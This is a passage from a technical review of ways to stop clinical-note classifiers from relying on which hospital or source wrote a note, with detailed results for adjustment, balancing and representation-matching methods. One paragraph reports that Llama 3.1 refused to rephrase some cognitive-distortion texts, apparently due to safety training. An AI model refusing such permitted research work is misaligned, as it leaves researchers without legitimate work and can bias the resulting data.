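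The gains were smaller on IMDb film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only about 18% were, so there was less confounding to remove. Over both tasks, Landeiro and Culotta compared the adjusted model (v = 10) with the unadjusted one at 32 levels of shift. The adjusted model was significantly better at 19 and worse at 8, with no significant difference at the other 5.

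Two further tests used shifts that had really happened, unlike the hospital experiments. In one, a model had to identify the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. Party and government status therefore coincided perfectly in the earlier speeches, so a model trained on them had no way to separate the two and could mistake the language of government for the language of Liberals. Adjustment did worse than discarding data until the groups were balanced when only five examples from the later parliament were added, but better when 58 were. Backdoor adjustment therefore needs at least some notes that go against each source's pattern.

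The other test, in the 2018 paper, used tweets by members of the US Congress. Landeiro and Culotta trained models on tweets from late 2013 to predict a member's party and tested them on ones from 2014 to 2016, with healthcare as the confounding topic. The link between topic and party changed naturally over time, though much less than in the artificial shifts. When the link had changed most, the unadjusted model's F1 score had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64, and the adjusted model scored about 0.08 higher.

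Landeiro and Culotta also propose a way to choose v. The developer draws many pairs of training and validation sets with different shifts from the data already available, tries several values of v on each, and picks the one with the highest

mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

Here λ sets how much average performance matters relative to stability, and is not the penalty from before. On the Twitter data, equal weighting led to v = 10, a strong preference for performance led to v = 5, and a strong preference for stability led to v = 50.

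### Results on SHAC

Howell and colleagues had used backdoor adjustment on notes from different services at one institution. Ding and colleagues then applied it in their first experiment on SHAC, where the training ratio was 0.4.

With word-presence vectors and v = 10, the adjusted model's AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the unadjusted model's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Adjustment lowered AUPRC by up to 0.02 when the gap between the sources widened and raised it by up to 0.04 when the gap reversed. Setting v to 1 or 100 gave similar results on average, but the results varied more between repeats.

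With Sentence-BERT embeddings, adjustment raised the score by up to 0.06, but the adjusted model's score still fell as the test ratio rose. When the two sources supplied equal numbers of notes, the adjusted model scored between 0.87 and 0.93, a wider range than with word-presence vectors.

Later in 2023, Ding and colleagues added Llama 2 embeddings and the hate-speech data, again with v = 10. The table gives robustness slopes before and after adjustment at a training ratio of 0.33, for test sets in which 48% of the SHAC notes and 44% of the hate-speech texts were positive.

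| Representation | SHAC, unadjusted | SHAC, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-presence vectors | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

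Adjustment nearly flattened every slope on SHAC except Sentence-BERT's. On the hate speech data, it removed almost all of the slope with word-presence vectors but only about half with the largest Llama 2 model. However, the adjusted word-presence model had clearly lower AUPRC on hate speech than the embedding-based models.

### Results across three datasets

Ding's thesis applied the method to both kinds of logistic regression as part of a wider comparison of models. Averaged over three datasets and both directions of the gap, adjustment reduced the size of the slope from 0.112 to 0.032 with word-presence vectors, but only from 0.108 to 0.080 with Sentence-BERT. The individual slopes may explain the difference. Each cell gives the slope before and after adjustment.

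| Representation and dataset | Training ratio 0.2 | Training ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-presence, cognitive distortion | −0.158 → −0.058 | 0.113 → −0.058 |
| Word-presence, hate speech | −0.154 → −0.024 | 0.150 → 0.045 |
| Word-presence, SHAC | −0.047 → −0.006 | 0.048 → 0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT, cognitive distortion | −0.216 → −0.149 | 0.079 → −0.173 |
| Sentence-BERT, hate speech | −0.139 → −0.049 | 0.067 → −0.044 |
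| Sentence-BERT, SHAC | −0.083 → −0.028 | 0.064 → −0.035 |

In four of the settings with a training ratio of 5, backdoor adjustment changed the slope from positive to negative, which counts as overcorrection. The clearest case is Sentence-BERT on cognitive distortion, where the adjusted model scored 0.63 when the test ratio matched the training ratio and 0.87 when it was reversed.

However, too strong an adjustment may not be the cause. With Sentence-BERT, the adjusted slopes are almost the same whichever source had the higher rate in training. If the models were still using the training rates, or had overcompensated for them, the two slopes should have opposite signs. Adjustment seems to have removed nearly all the influence of the training rates and left a separate tendency to do better when positives come from the first source. That source's positives may be easier to recognise, or its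 texts may get higher scores whatever their label. In that case, lowering v would hide the problem at one training ratio and make it worse at the other.

The AUPRC figures are also more favourable to Sentence-BERT than the mean slope is. Adjustment raised the average worst case from 0.72 to 0.82 with Sentence-BERT and from 0.69 to 0.77 with word-presence vectors. It lowered the average best case from 0.88 to 0.81 with Sentence-BERT and from 0.85 to 0.79 with word-presence vectors. A team would therefore lose nearly as much if the rates stayed the same as it would gain if they reversed.

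On SHAC, backdoor adjustment raised the worst-case score with word-presence vectors from about 0.90 to about 0.95. But a fine-tuned Llama-2 without adjustment did at least as well on the same test, so a stronger model could be as useful as adjustment when the notes state the outcome plainly.

The hate-speech results with word-presence vectors are contradictory. In one table of the thesis, the worst-case score falls after adjustment, from 0.51 to 0.44 at a training ratio of 0.2 and from 0.54 to 0.46 at a ratio of 5. In the summary table, it rises from 0.54 to 0.63 and from 0.58 to 0.67 at the same ratios. Ding does not explain the discrepancy. The summary figures fit the slopes better, but Ding writes that adjustment did not help on this dataset, which matches the first table. Both sets of scores are poor, since a random ranking would get about 0.5.

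### Where the method runs into trouble

Backdoor adjustment requires the source of every training note, and errors in that record make it less effective. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta deliberately recorded the wrong gender for some Twitter users. The standard deviation of F1 across tests rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.062 with 20% wrong. Errors weaken the recorded source's association with the outcome, so the source variable accounts for less of the difference in outcome rates and the words account for more.

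If the training notes lack a source, a developer can predict it with a separate classifier, provided that some other notes with known sources are available to train one. Landeiro and Culotta tested two ways to deal with that classifier's mistakes. One discards texts whose predicted source is uncertain, which can use up much of the training data. The other estimates the true correlation r between source and outcome from the observed correlation r′:

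r = r′ × √(1 + V_error / V_z)

where V_error is the variance of the classifier's errors and V_z is the variance of the source. The algorithm then changes some of the predicted sources to bring the observed correlation closer to the estimate. In some settings, this worked about as well as knowing the true values. Hospital notes may be an easier case than gender on Twitter, since classifiers can often identify a note's source almost perfectly.

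Adjusting for a variable that the text barely reveals can make predictions worse. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive, adjusting for the type of business improved F1 by up to 20%, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly reduced it. A classifier trained to identify gender from the reviews scored only 0.64, so there was little confounding to remove. Before adjusting for department or note type, a team should check that the notes reveal that variable and that outcome rates differ between departments or note types.

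Adjusting for several variables at once also requires a weight for every combination of their values. Five hospitals, four departments and three note types make 60 combinations, and many might have few notes or none. Landeiro and Culotta suggest treating the variables as independent when there are too many combinations to count, but hospitals often violate this assumption because they differ in which departments supplied their notes.

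A hospital that contributed no training notes has no term in the sum. Predictions for its notes are averages based on the other hospitals' rates, and they can be badly wrong. If only 2% of a third hospital's notes were positive, a note there containing the phrase from the two-hospital example would have a 6% chance of the outcome, but the adjusted model would still give 50%. The ranking could still be useful, because the averaging doesn't affect it and the model has learned to rely less on the old hospitals' signatures. Ding and colleagues tested only on the sources they had trained on, so their results don't show how good the ranking would be for notes from other sources.

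Embeddings make the adjustment harder because they have no separate position for a header or an abbreviation. Information about the source can be spread over hundreds or thousands of numbers that also describe the patient, so the model can't give less weight to the source without affecting how it uses information about the patient. Ding and colleagues suggest that this mixing of context into each number may be why word-presence vectors benefited more. They also note that the best v may depend on the number of features, which ranged from 384 for Sentence-BERT to 8,192 for the largest Llama 2. Because they used v = 10 throughout, their comparison can't show whether embeddings benefited less because of how they represent text or because v was poorly chosen.

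All these hospital-note results come from logistic regression on fixed representations. In a fine-tuned language model, the representation can change during training, so a source variable added at the last layer might not stop the layers below from learning the source. Ding leaves the extension to neural networks for future work.

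## Balancing the outcome across sources before training

A developer can change the training set so that every source has the same positive rate, rather than changing the model as backdoor adjustment does. A note's source then does not help predict its label, so training should not lead the model to give weight to the source signature.

In the two-hospital example, the header that was common at A raised the estimate from 14% to 46%. If both hospitals had a positive rate of 50%, the estimate would be 50% with or without the header. The header would still identify the hospital, but it would not help predict the outcome.

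### Why ordinary class balancing is not enough

Developers often balance a dataset by making positive and negative notes equally common overall, which can leave the link between source and outcome intact. For example, if hospitals A and B contribute 400 notes each, with 200 positives at A and 40 at B, the pool has 240 positives and 560 negatives. If the developer copies positives at random until there are 560, the positive rate rises to about 70% at A and 21% at B. The odds of a positive label are nine times as high at A as at B both before and after the copying.

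In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) contrast class balancing with joint balancing, which makes the label and the source statistically independent. They trained BERT to predict whether readers had rated an Amazon review as helpful. They added an artificial signature by changing common words such as "the" to "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others, then tested the models on reviews in which the signature had no link to the rating. Accuracy on the group the model handled worst was 9% after class balancing and 40% after joint balancing, which is a large improvement but still poor for a yes-or-no question.

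### DistMatch and reweighting

Ding's form of joint balancing is called DistMatch. It leaves the source with the higher positive rate unchanged and alters the other source until the rates match:

positives needed = notes in the source × positive rate in the other source

Hospital B needs 400 × 50%, or 200 positives. The developer raises the hospital's positives from 40 to 200 and randomly discards 160 of its 360 negatives.

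| Hospital | Positive before | Negative before | Positive after | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 40 | 360 | 200 | 200 |

Each hospital still supplies 400 notes, but the overall positive rate has risen from 30% to 50%. A model that learned only the clinical phrase from these notes would give a probability of 75% when the phrase is present and 33% when it is absent, whereas the correct figures for the original pool are 56% and 18%. As with backdoor adjustment, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities need recalibrating.

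Reweighting keeps the overall rate at 30%. The developer changes no notes, but multiplies each one's influence on training by

weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

If label and source were independent, B's positives would make up 30% × 50%, or 15%, of the pool. They make up 5%, so each gets a weight of 3. B's negatives get 0.78, A's positives 0.6 and A's negatives 1.4, which gives both hospitals a weighted rate of 30%. The drawback is that an unusual or mislabelled note among B's 40 positives now counts three times as much in training.

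Discarding notes is even simpler. The developer could keep B's 40 positives and only 40 of its negatives, but that would throw away 320 labelled notes. These methods are crude, but Müller and Berens (2026) found in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that rebalancing remains a strong baseline in medical imaging.

### Where the extra positives come from

Ding tried four ways of producing the additional positive texts. One was resampling, which draws repeatedly from the existing positive texts, so each of B's 40 would appear about five times.

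Mixup averages the numerical representations of two texts, and does the same with their labels:

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing a positive text with a negative one at λ = 0.8 produces an example with a label of 0.8. The mixed example is a list of numbers and can't be read as a note.

Word-level editing replaces some words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, swaps words or deletes them, changing about a tenth of the text each time. It takes little effort but can make the label wrong. For example, swapping the verbs in "denies alcohol, uses cocaine" gives "uses alcohol, denies cocaine", but the note would keep its positive label for drug use.

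For the fourth method, Ding asked Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, for ten rephrasings of each text.

An earlier experiment suggested that generated text can hurt performance. Ding added examples to improve BERT's detection of rare cognitive distortions, without balancing any sources. For the two rarest types, AUPRC rose from 0.214 to 0.228 with word-level edits and to 0.229 with the best mixup setting, but fell to 0.155 or less with messages written by GPT-2, an early generative model. Some of those messages did not express the intended distortion.

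### What balancing gained and cost

The table gives Ding's AUPRC results for logistic regression on Sentence-BERT embeddings, before and after DistMatch with resampling. The training sets had the same size and positive rates as those in the two-hospital example.

| Dataset | Training ratio | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortion | 0.2 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.85 |
| Cognitive distortion | 5 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.72 |
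| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| SHAC | 0.2 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.93 |
| SHAC | 5 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.92 |

On average, the worst case rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and the best case fell from 0.88 to 0.83. With these embeddings, backdoor adjustment did about as well in the worst case but slightly worse in the best case. With word-presence vectors, DistMatch raised the average worst case from 0.69 to 0.74, a smaller gain than with backdoor adjustment.

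Mixup scored within 0.01 of resampling in every row of the table. Copied examples did about as well as new ones, so the benefit seems to come from equal outcome rates across sources rather than from added variety.

Balancing did not flatten every slope. On the cognitive-distortion data, the slope after resampling was still −0.118 at a training ratio of 0.2 and −0.085 at a ratio of 5. The outcome is equally common in each source after balancing, so something other than a difference in rates must cause these slopes. Backdoor adjustment left a similar pattern, which fits the earlier suggestion that one source's positives are easier to recognise.

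Ding also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the balanced data and compared DistMatch with a cruder method that adds four new versions of every text without changing the sources' positive rates. The figures are averages over the three datasets and both training ratios.

| Training data | Size of slope | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.168 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| DistMatch, mixup | 0.080 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
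| DistMatch, resampling | 0.070 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| DistMatch, word-level edits | 0.054 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Four new versions, mixup | 0.097 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Four new versions, resampling | 0.045 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Four new versions, word-level edits | 0.038 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Adding four edited versions of every text gives the best slope and, according to Ding, the largest average improvement in robustness (77%), but its scores are not far above the 0.5 that a random ranking would get. On hate speech at a training ratio of 0.2, the model was insensitive to the source rates (slope 0.001) because it could not do the task, with an AUPRC of 0.50 in both the best and the worst case.

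DistMatch with mixup is the most convincing result in the table because it improved both cases, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On cognitive distortion, the unadjusted RoBERTa's worst-case scores were 0.46 and 0.40 in these runs, compared with 0.58 and 0.62 in Ding's other experiments. Against the higher baseline of 0.58, the gain at a training ratio of 0.2 would shrink from 0.21 to 0.09.

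### Why rephrasing disappointed

Ding tested rephrasing only on cognitive distortion. With Sentence-BERT, rephrasing raised the worst-case score from 0.59 to 0.65 at a training ratio of 0.2 and from 0.71 to 0.81 at a ratio of 5. Copying the existing positives scored higher at both ratios. With word-presence vectors, rephrasing did slightly better than copying at one ratio and worse at the other.

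Part of the problem was that Llama rephrased only 763 of 800 texts. It refused 24, responded to 12 as if there were no text, and treated one as cut off. Ding attributes the refusals to safety training, since distorted thoughts can look like harmful content. The refusals are a concern for a method meant to produce more positives, because the texts a model refuses may be the clearest examples.

The rephrasings also drifted in meaning. When Ding trained BERT on the original texts and ran it on the rephrased ones, it gave very low probabilities to nearly half of the rephrased positives. This may simply be because the new wording differed from BERT's training texts, but Ding also noticed that Llama tended to make the tone more positive. A more balanced rephrasing of "I always ruin everything" may no longer contain a distortion, yet it is still labeled as containing one.

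Finally, a classifier could accurately tell the generated texts from the originals. In the two-hospital example, 160 of the 400 positives after balancing would be machine-written, and none of the negatives would. Machine style would then always indicate a positive label in training but be absent from the hospital's real notes, so the developer would have replaced one confounder with another. Rephrasing the same share of positives and negatives at both hospitals should prevent this, though Ding did not test it. Newer models may preserve meaning better than Llama 3.1, but if their style is recognisable, the same precaution applies.

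### Rewriting notes in another clinician's style

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual augmentation. They generated estimates of how a patient's note would have looked if another clinician had written it, and kept the patient's label. If the same patients appear in several clinicians' styles, style no longer predicts the condition. In HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes*, Wald describes the question for the language model as "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?"

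Simply imitating a clinician's style can introduce errors. For example, if Dr. Beth mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records their readings, a model that copies her style may invent readings for other patients. The team therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results before estimating what a different clinician would have written.

Their main clinical experiment used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For each patient, they took the last progress note, written during the hospital stay. They then found a similar patient who had the same clinician at that stage but whose discharge summary was by someone else. The estimate was

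new summary = patient's progress note + (match's summary − match's progress note)

Each term is a numerical representation of a note. If one coordinate was 0.2 in the patient's progress note and rose from 0.3 to 0.7 between the match's two notes, its estimated value would be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The main results therefore came from altered representations rather than rewritten text, although the team also tried prompting a language model.

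Feder, Wald and colleagues trained a model to find medical conditions in MIMIC-III notes and tested it on notes from a 2010 competition, which they describe as coming from Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Counterfactual augmentation raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. In a second task, finding leftover personal information in notes from Partners, it raised F1 from 0.669 to 0.719, while reweighting raised it to 0.700. Adding examples that a language model generated without matching lowered F1 slightly, to 0.665.

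These are some of the few results on real clinical notes from other institutions. But the team did not vary the positive rates within each source, so the experiment can't separate reduced confounding from the general benefit of seeing more writing styles. In a more specific test, the team selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating, then tested on reviews where that correlation had changed. Accuracy was 0.64 without adjustment, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 when GPT-4 had rewritten matched reviews to mention food more or less.

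Rewriting can still lose clinical facts. The paper includes an invented discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension. When GPT-4 rewrote the summary in the style of a terser doctor, it described him as "a middle-aged man" and left out the hypertension. If the label were hypertension, the new note would be a positive example with no evidence of the condition.

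Reweighting avoids such errors but needs more data, especially when source and outcome are strongly linked. In the team's simulations, augmentation did better than reweighting on small samples, even when the generated examples were quite inaccurate. As the sample grew, reweighting kept improving and overtook augmentation with the least accurate examples.

### When equal rates are the wrong target

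Balancing can do harm if the difference between hospitals is real and lasting. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of patients. The smaller group made up 20% of the data and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the larger one. After reweighting, a logistic regression missed 36.8% of the smaller group's cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 people in that group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the increase.

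Reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's own rate, so the smaller group's predictions move further from its own rate. The same could happen to a small specialist hospital pooled with a large general one. However, the simulated models received group membership as an input, and a text model that has to infer the hospital from wording might shift less predictably. The objection also doesn't apply if the hospitals' outcome rates differ only because of how the team sampled the notes.

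A developer can also leave the training data unbalanced and correct the predictions afterwards. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, recalibrate each group to one common rate. In terms of odds, the correction is

new odds = predicted odds × odds at the common rate / odds at the group's training rate

In the two-hospital example, the model that uses the source assigns notes with the clinical phrase a probability of 75% at A and 25% at B. With a common rate of 30%, the formula changes both to 56%, which is the source-blind answer.

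Kina and Petersen tested the approach on chest X-rays for collapsed lung, where a model had learned to rely on the drains that doctors insert to treat it. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain suggested the wrong answer, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it suggested the right one. The test set had only 100 images. The method requires knowing which group each new case belongs to, which is easy when the group is the hospital. But the formula multiplies all of a hospital's odds by the same number, so it cannot correct how the model ranks notes within that hospital.

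Balancing by hospital also does not remove confounding from other sources. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced images of digits on one artificial marking but left a second marking correlated with the label, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group. Outcome rates in notes balanced by hospital may still differ by department or note type, and balancing all three at once leaves too few notes per combination, as happens with backdoor adjustment.

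### Preventing the gap when collecting notes

A team can avoid some of this work by planning the collection. Ding lists restriction and matching among the standard ways to control confounding when designing a study. Restriction would limit the collection to comparable notes, such as discharge summaries from the same years at every hospital. SHAC's two sources, by contrast, differ in both note type and period. Restriction makes the sources harder to tell apart, but it does not by itself equalise their positive rates.

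Every site should use the same sampling rule. If one hospital selects notes that are likely to mention drug use and another selects at random, the rates of drug use in their samples will differ for no clinical reason. In SHAC, for example, active learning supplied a larger share of the training sections from Washington than of those from MIMIC-III. Using the same rule removes this artificial difference but preserves any real difference between sites.

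Matching goes further by collecting the same numbers of positive and negative notes at each hospital. It takes more annotation. To find 200 positives, annotators would need to read about 400 random notes at A and 2,000 at B. A keyword search would reduce the reading, but it tends to find the most obvious positives. A search for "alcohol" would also miss positive notes at a hospital where staff write "EtOH" instead.

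The extra reading adds variety to the training data, which resampling cannot do. Two hundred different positives from B show more of the ways its clinicians describe the condition than 40 positives copied five times. With four positives, DistMatch would copy each one 50 times, and a large model could memorise them, including details unrelated to the outcome. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise notes that resampling images works only if enough diversity remains afterwards. The dementia researchers who added only healthy people from Wisconsin had no positives from there to copy.

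## Training models whose internal representations do not separate the sources

Instead of balancing the training notes, a developer can leave them as they are and change the training objective. A fine-tuned language model has an encoder, which turns a note x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Ordinary training adjusts both to minimise the average prediction error, L_outcome.

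Maximum mean discrepancy and domain-adversarial training penalise differences between sources in the encoder's representations. Group distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation change how errors at each source count towards the training loss. All four methods require the source of every training note, but not the source of new notes.

### Penalising differences between the sources

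Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average representations of two sources:

MMD = ‖ average Φ(x) at A − average Φ(x) at B ‖

loss = L_outcome + λ × MMD²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one training step, the software encodes a small batch of notes from both hospitals and averages each hospital's representations. It adds the squared distance between the averages, multiplied by λ, to the prediction error, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

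Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the clinical evidence and one for the source. If the source number is 1 for every note from source A and 0 for every note from source B, it adds 1 to MMD², and training can lower the loss by shrinking the source number. Tan and colleagues describe a fuller version of MMD² that first transforms the representations, so that differences in spread and shape count as well as differences in the average.

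Domain-adversarial training (DANN, after "domain-adversarial neural network") adds a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts the source from the representation. The encoder's loss is

loss = L_outcome − λ × L_source

where L_source is the adversary's error. In each step, the outcome classifier predicts the label and the adversary predicts the hospital. The adversary's weights then change to lower L_source, while the encoder's weights change to lower L_outcome and raise L_source. A component called a gradient reversal layer makes this possible in a single pass. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the correction that comes back by −λ. After training, the developer discards the adversary. If the method has worked, no classifier can tell the hospitals apart from the representation.

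### Protecting the worst group, and requiring one classifier for all

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

loss = max over groups g of L_outcome(g)

At each step, the software calculates the average error in each group, gives more weight to the groups with higher errors, and updates the model to reduce the weighted total. If hospitals A and B start with equal weights and have errors of 0.9 and 0.3, one weight update with a step size of 1 multiplies their weights by e^0.9 and e^0.3. A then has 65% of the total weight and B has 35%.

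GDRO does not hide the source, and whether it reduces a model's reliance on it depends on the choice of groups. In the two-hospital example, the model that uses the source gives the correct training probabilities at both hospitals. If the groups are the hospitals, as in Tan and colleagues' formula, no other model with the same clinical evidence has a lower worst-group error. If each group is a combination of hospital and outcome, hospital B's positive notes are a separate group. The source-using model misses all of them at a 50% cut-off, so GDRO would give them more weight.

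Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible at every source:

minimise the sum of L_outcome over the sources, subject to the classifier being optimal for each source

That condition is too hard to enforce exactly, so in practice each training step adds a penalty instead. The software calculates how quickly the error on each hospital's notes would change if the classifier's output were rescaled, and penalises the model for any hospital where rescaling would reduce the error.

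IRM has a serious problem when the hospitals' positive rates differ. A note with the clinical phrase has a 75% chance of being positive at A and a 25% chance at B, so no classifier that uses only the phrase can be optimal at both, and a source-blind representation fails IRM's condition. A representation that also identifies the hospital satisfies the condition, because one classifier can then give 75% at A and 25% at B. When notes identify their hospital almost perfectly, IRM could therefore encourage the model to rely on the source, which the developer wants to prevent.

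### What overall matching removes

MMD and DANN have a different problem when the positive rates are unequal. Suppose the clinical number in the two-number representation is 1 for every positive note and 0 for every negative one. Its average at each hospital is then the positive rate, 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B. After training has removed the source number, MMD² is still (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.16. The penalty can fall further only if the encoder weakens the clinical evidence or distorts it at one hospital.

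An adversary causes the same problem. Given only the clinical number, it could predict A for positive notes and B for negative ones and be right for 560 of the 800 notes. The encoder would then be penalized for clinical information that has nothing to do with either hospital's writing style. Tan and colleagues cite a similar argument by Kumar and colleagues, who warn that adversarial methods can be counterproductive when the label is naturally correlated with the source.

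Matching the representations completely would reduce accuracy. If they had the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier using them would flag the same share of notes, q, at each. It would mislabel at least |50% − q| of A's notes and |q − 10%| of B's. These add up to at least 40%, so it would mislabel at least 20% of the pooled notes, however clearly the clinicians wrote. A classifier that flagged nothing would mislabel only 30%. A small λ avoids a complete match but may leave much of the source signature in place.

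### Matching within each outcome

The remedy is to compare positive notes with positive notes and negative notes with negative notes:

penalty = MMD²(A's positives, B's positives) + MMD²(A's negatives, B's negatives)

Only the source number adds to this penalty, because the perfect clinical number is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives at both hospitals. The adversarial version, conditional DANN (CDANN), gives the adversary the true label along with the representation. The adversary can still use the label to predict that a positive note probably came from A, and the encoder cannot prevent this because it cannot change the label. The encoder can reduce the adversary's accuracy only by removing information about the source that the label does not already provide.

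Within-outcome matching is also the target that Tan and colleagues derive from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction would be the same if another hospital had written the note. They start with the share of notes that receive a given prediction ŷ:

P(ŷ) = Σ_y Σ_z P(ŷ | y, z) × P(y | z) × P(z)

A counterfactually invariant model's predictions do not depend on the source among notes with the same label, at least under their assumptions. P(ŷ | y, z) is then just P(ŷ | y), which can move outside the sum over sources. What is left inside that sum is the overall rate, P(y):

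P(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) × P(y)

The sources' positive rates have dropped out, which is why the source-blind model flagged 256 notes both before and after the hospitals' rates reversed.

The proof requires only independence within each outcome, which a team can measure. A model can therefore have a constant average error without being fully counterfactually invariant. The guarantee also requires a fixed overall rate, and the model must make the same kinds of error on new notes as on old ones.

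Unrecorded factors complicate the choice of target. Poverty, for instance, might affect both which hospital patients attend and whether they have the condition. According to Tan and colleagues, matching within outcomes is still correct if the condition shapes the text, but if the text determines the label, the predictions should be independent of the source overall. They also warn that the clinical evidence may be linked to the source. If one hospital sees sicker patients, its positive notes will describe more severe disease, and matching could discard that information.

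### The thesis results with RoBERTa

Ding fine-tuned RoBERTa with MMD, GDRO and DANN on the three datasets, using the same 800-text training sets as the unadjusted models. MMD and DANN matched the sources overall, not separately within each outcome. The figures are averages over the datasets and both training ratios.

| Training method | Size of slope | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.168 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
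| MMD | 0.054 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GDRO | 0.132 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| DANN | 0.247 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

MMD looks clearly best, but the comparison with the unadjusted model is unfair. The unadjusted model trained for 20 epochs and the others for three, except DANN on SHAC, which trained for six. Longer training may have given the unadjusted model more opportunity to learn the source.

On cognitive distortion, the unadjusted model also did much worse in these runs than in Ding's other experiments. Measured against its higher worst-case scores from those experiments, MMD's gains at the two training ratios shrink from 0.19 and 0.32 to 0.07 and 0.10, and GDRO's shrink to 0.01 at both.

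GDRO's slope also makes it look better than it is on hate speech at a training ratio of 5. The slope was about as flat as MMD's (0.067 against 0.066), and Ding calls the two comparable. But GDRO scored 0.49 in the best case and 0.59 in the worst, while MMD scored 0.78 and 0.69. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

When Ding calculated AUPRC separately for each source, the gap between the two sources was usually wider with MMD than with GDRO or DANN. A model can be stable on the pooled texts and still perform noticeably worse on one source than on the other.

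### Why DANN failed

DANN overcorrected in all six settings, giving a slope with the opposite sign to the unadjusted model's. Its average best case of 0.37 is well below the score of a random ranking.

DANN's scores on SHAC suggest that it retained information about which hospital a note came from, used it the wrong way round, and lost almost everything else. It scored 0.36 and 0.35 in the best case and 0.78 and 0.80 in the worst. The hospitals' positive rates in these test sets were 83% and 17%. A model with no information about drug use would score about 0.34 in the best case and 0.80 in the worst if it ranked every note from the hospital with fewer positives in training above every note from the other.

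Ding's plots of the representations support the same conclusion. They use t-SNE, which shows long lists of numbers as points, with similar ones close together. Under MMD, the SHAC notes from the two sources were mixed together, but under DANN they formed two clearly separated groups, one for each source. DANN is supposed to prevent this separation, so the adversarial part of the training probably failed.

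An encoder can raise the adversary's error by making the adversary's guesses consistently wrong. If the encoder swaps the signals for hospitals A and B, the adversary predicts the wrong hospital every time, but the representation still separates the hospitals perfectly. An outcome classifier that had relied on the old signals would then rank the notes backwards. This could explain the scores, though Ding did not test it. Ding also cautions that t-SNE simplifies the representations and can mislead.

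In the thesis, Ding credits DANN with the highest best-case score on hate speech, but in the summary table DANN's best-case scores there are 0.35 and 0.38, the lowest of any method. DANN did have higher worst-case scores than MMD and GDRO, which is presumably what Ding meant.

### A larger comparison: the DeconDTN toolkit

Tan and colleagues built their toolkit on DomainBed, a standard test suite for image models. The toolkit creates training and test sets with chosen prevalence ratios and includes 19 training algorithms. They compared 18 of these by fine-tuning BERT. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best combination five times. They tuned the unadjusted model the same way as the others, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the thesis.

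As in their test of the unadjusted model, about 80% of one source's texts and 20% of the other's were positive in training, and the main test reversed those rates. They used the same three source tasks (SHAC, hate speech and deaths in hospital), plus three attribute tasks, in which something else takes the place of the source:

- the patient's sex, when predicting death in hospital
- whether an online comment mentions Black people, when detecting toxic comments
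- whether a text is fiction, when judging if one sentence follows from another

The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group after the reversal. The last column is the average over the three attribute tasks.

| Method | SHAC | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average | Attribute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Balancing by discarding texts | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
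| Balancing by upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
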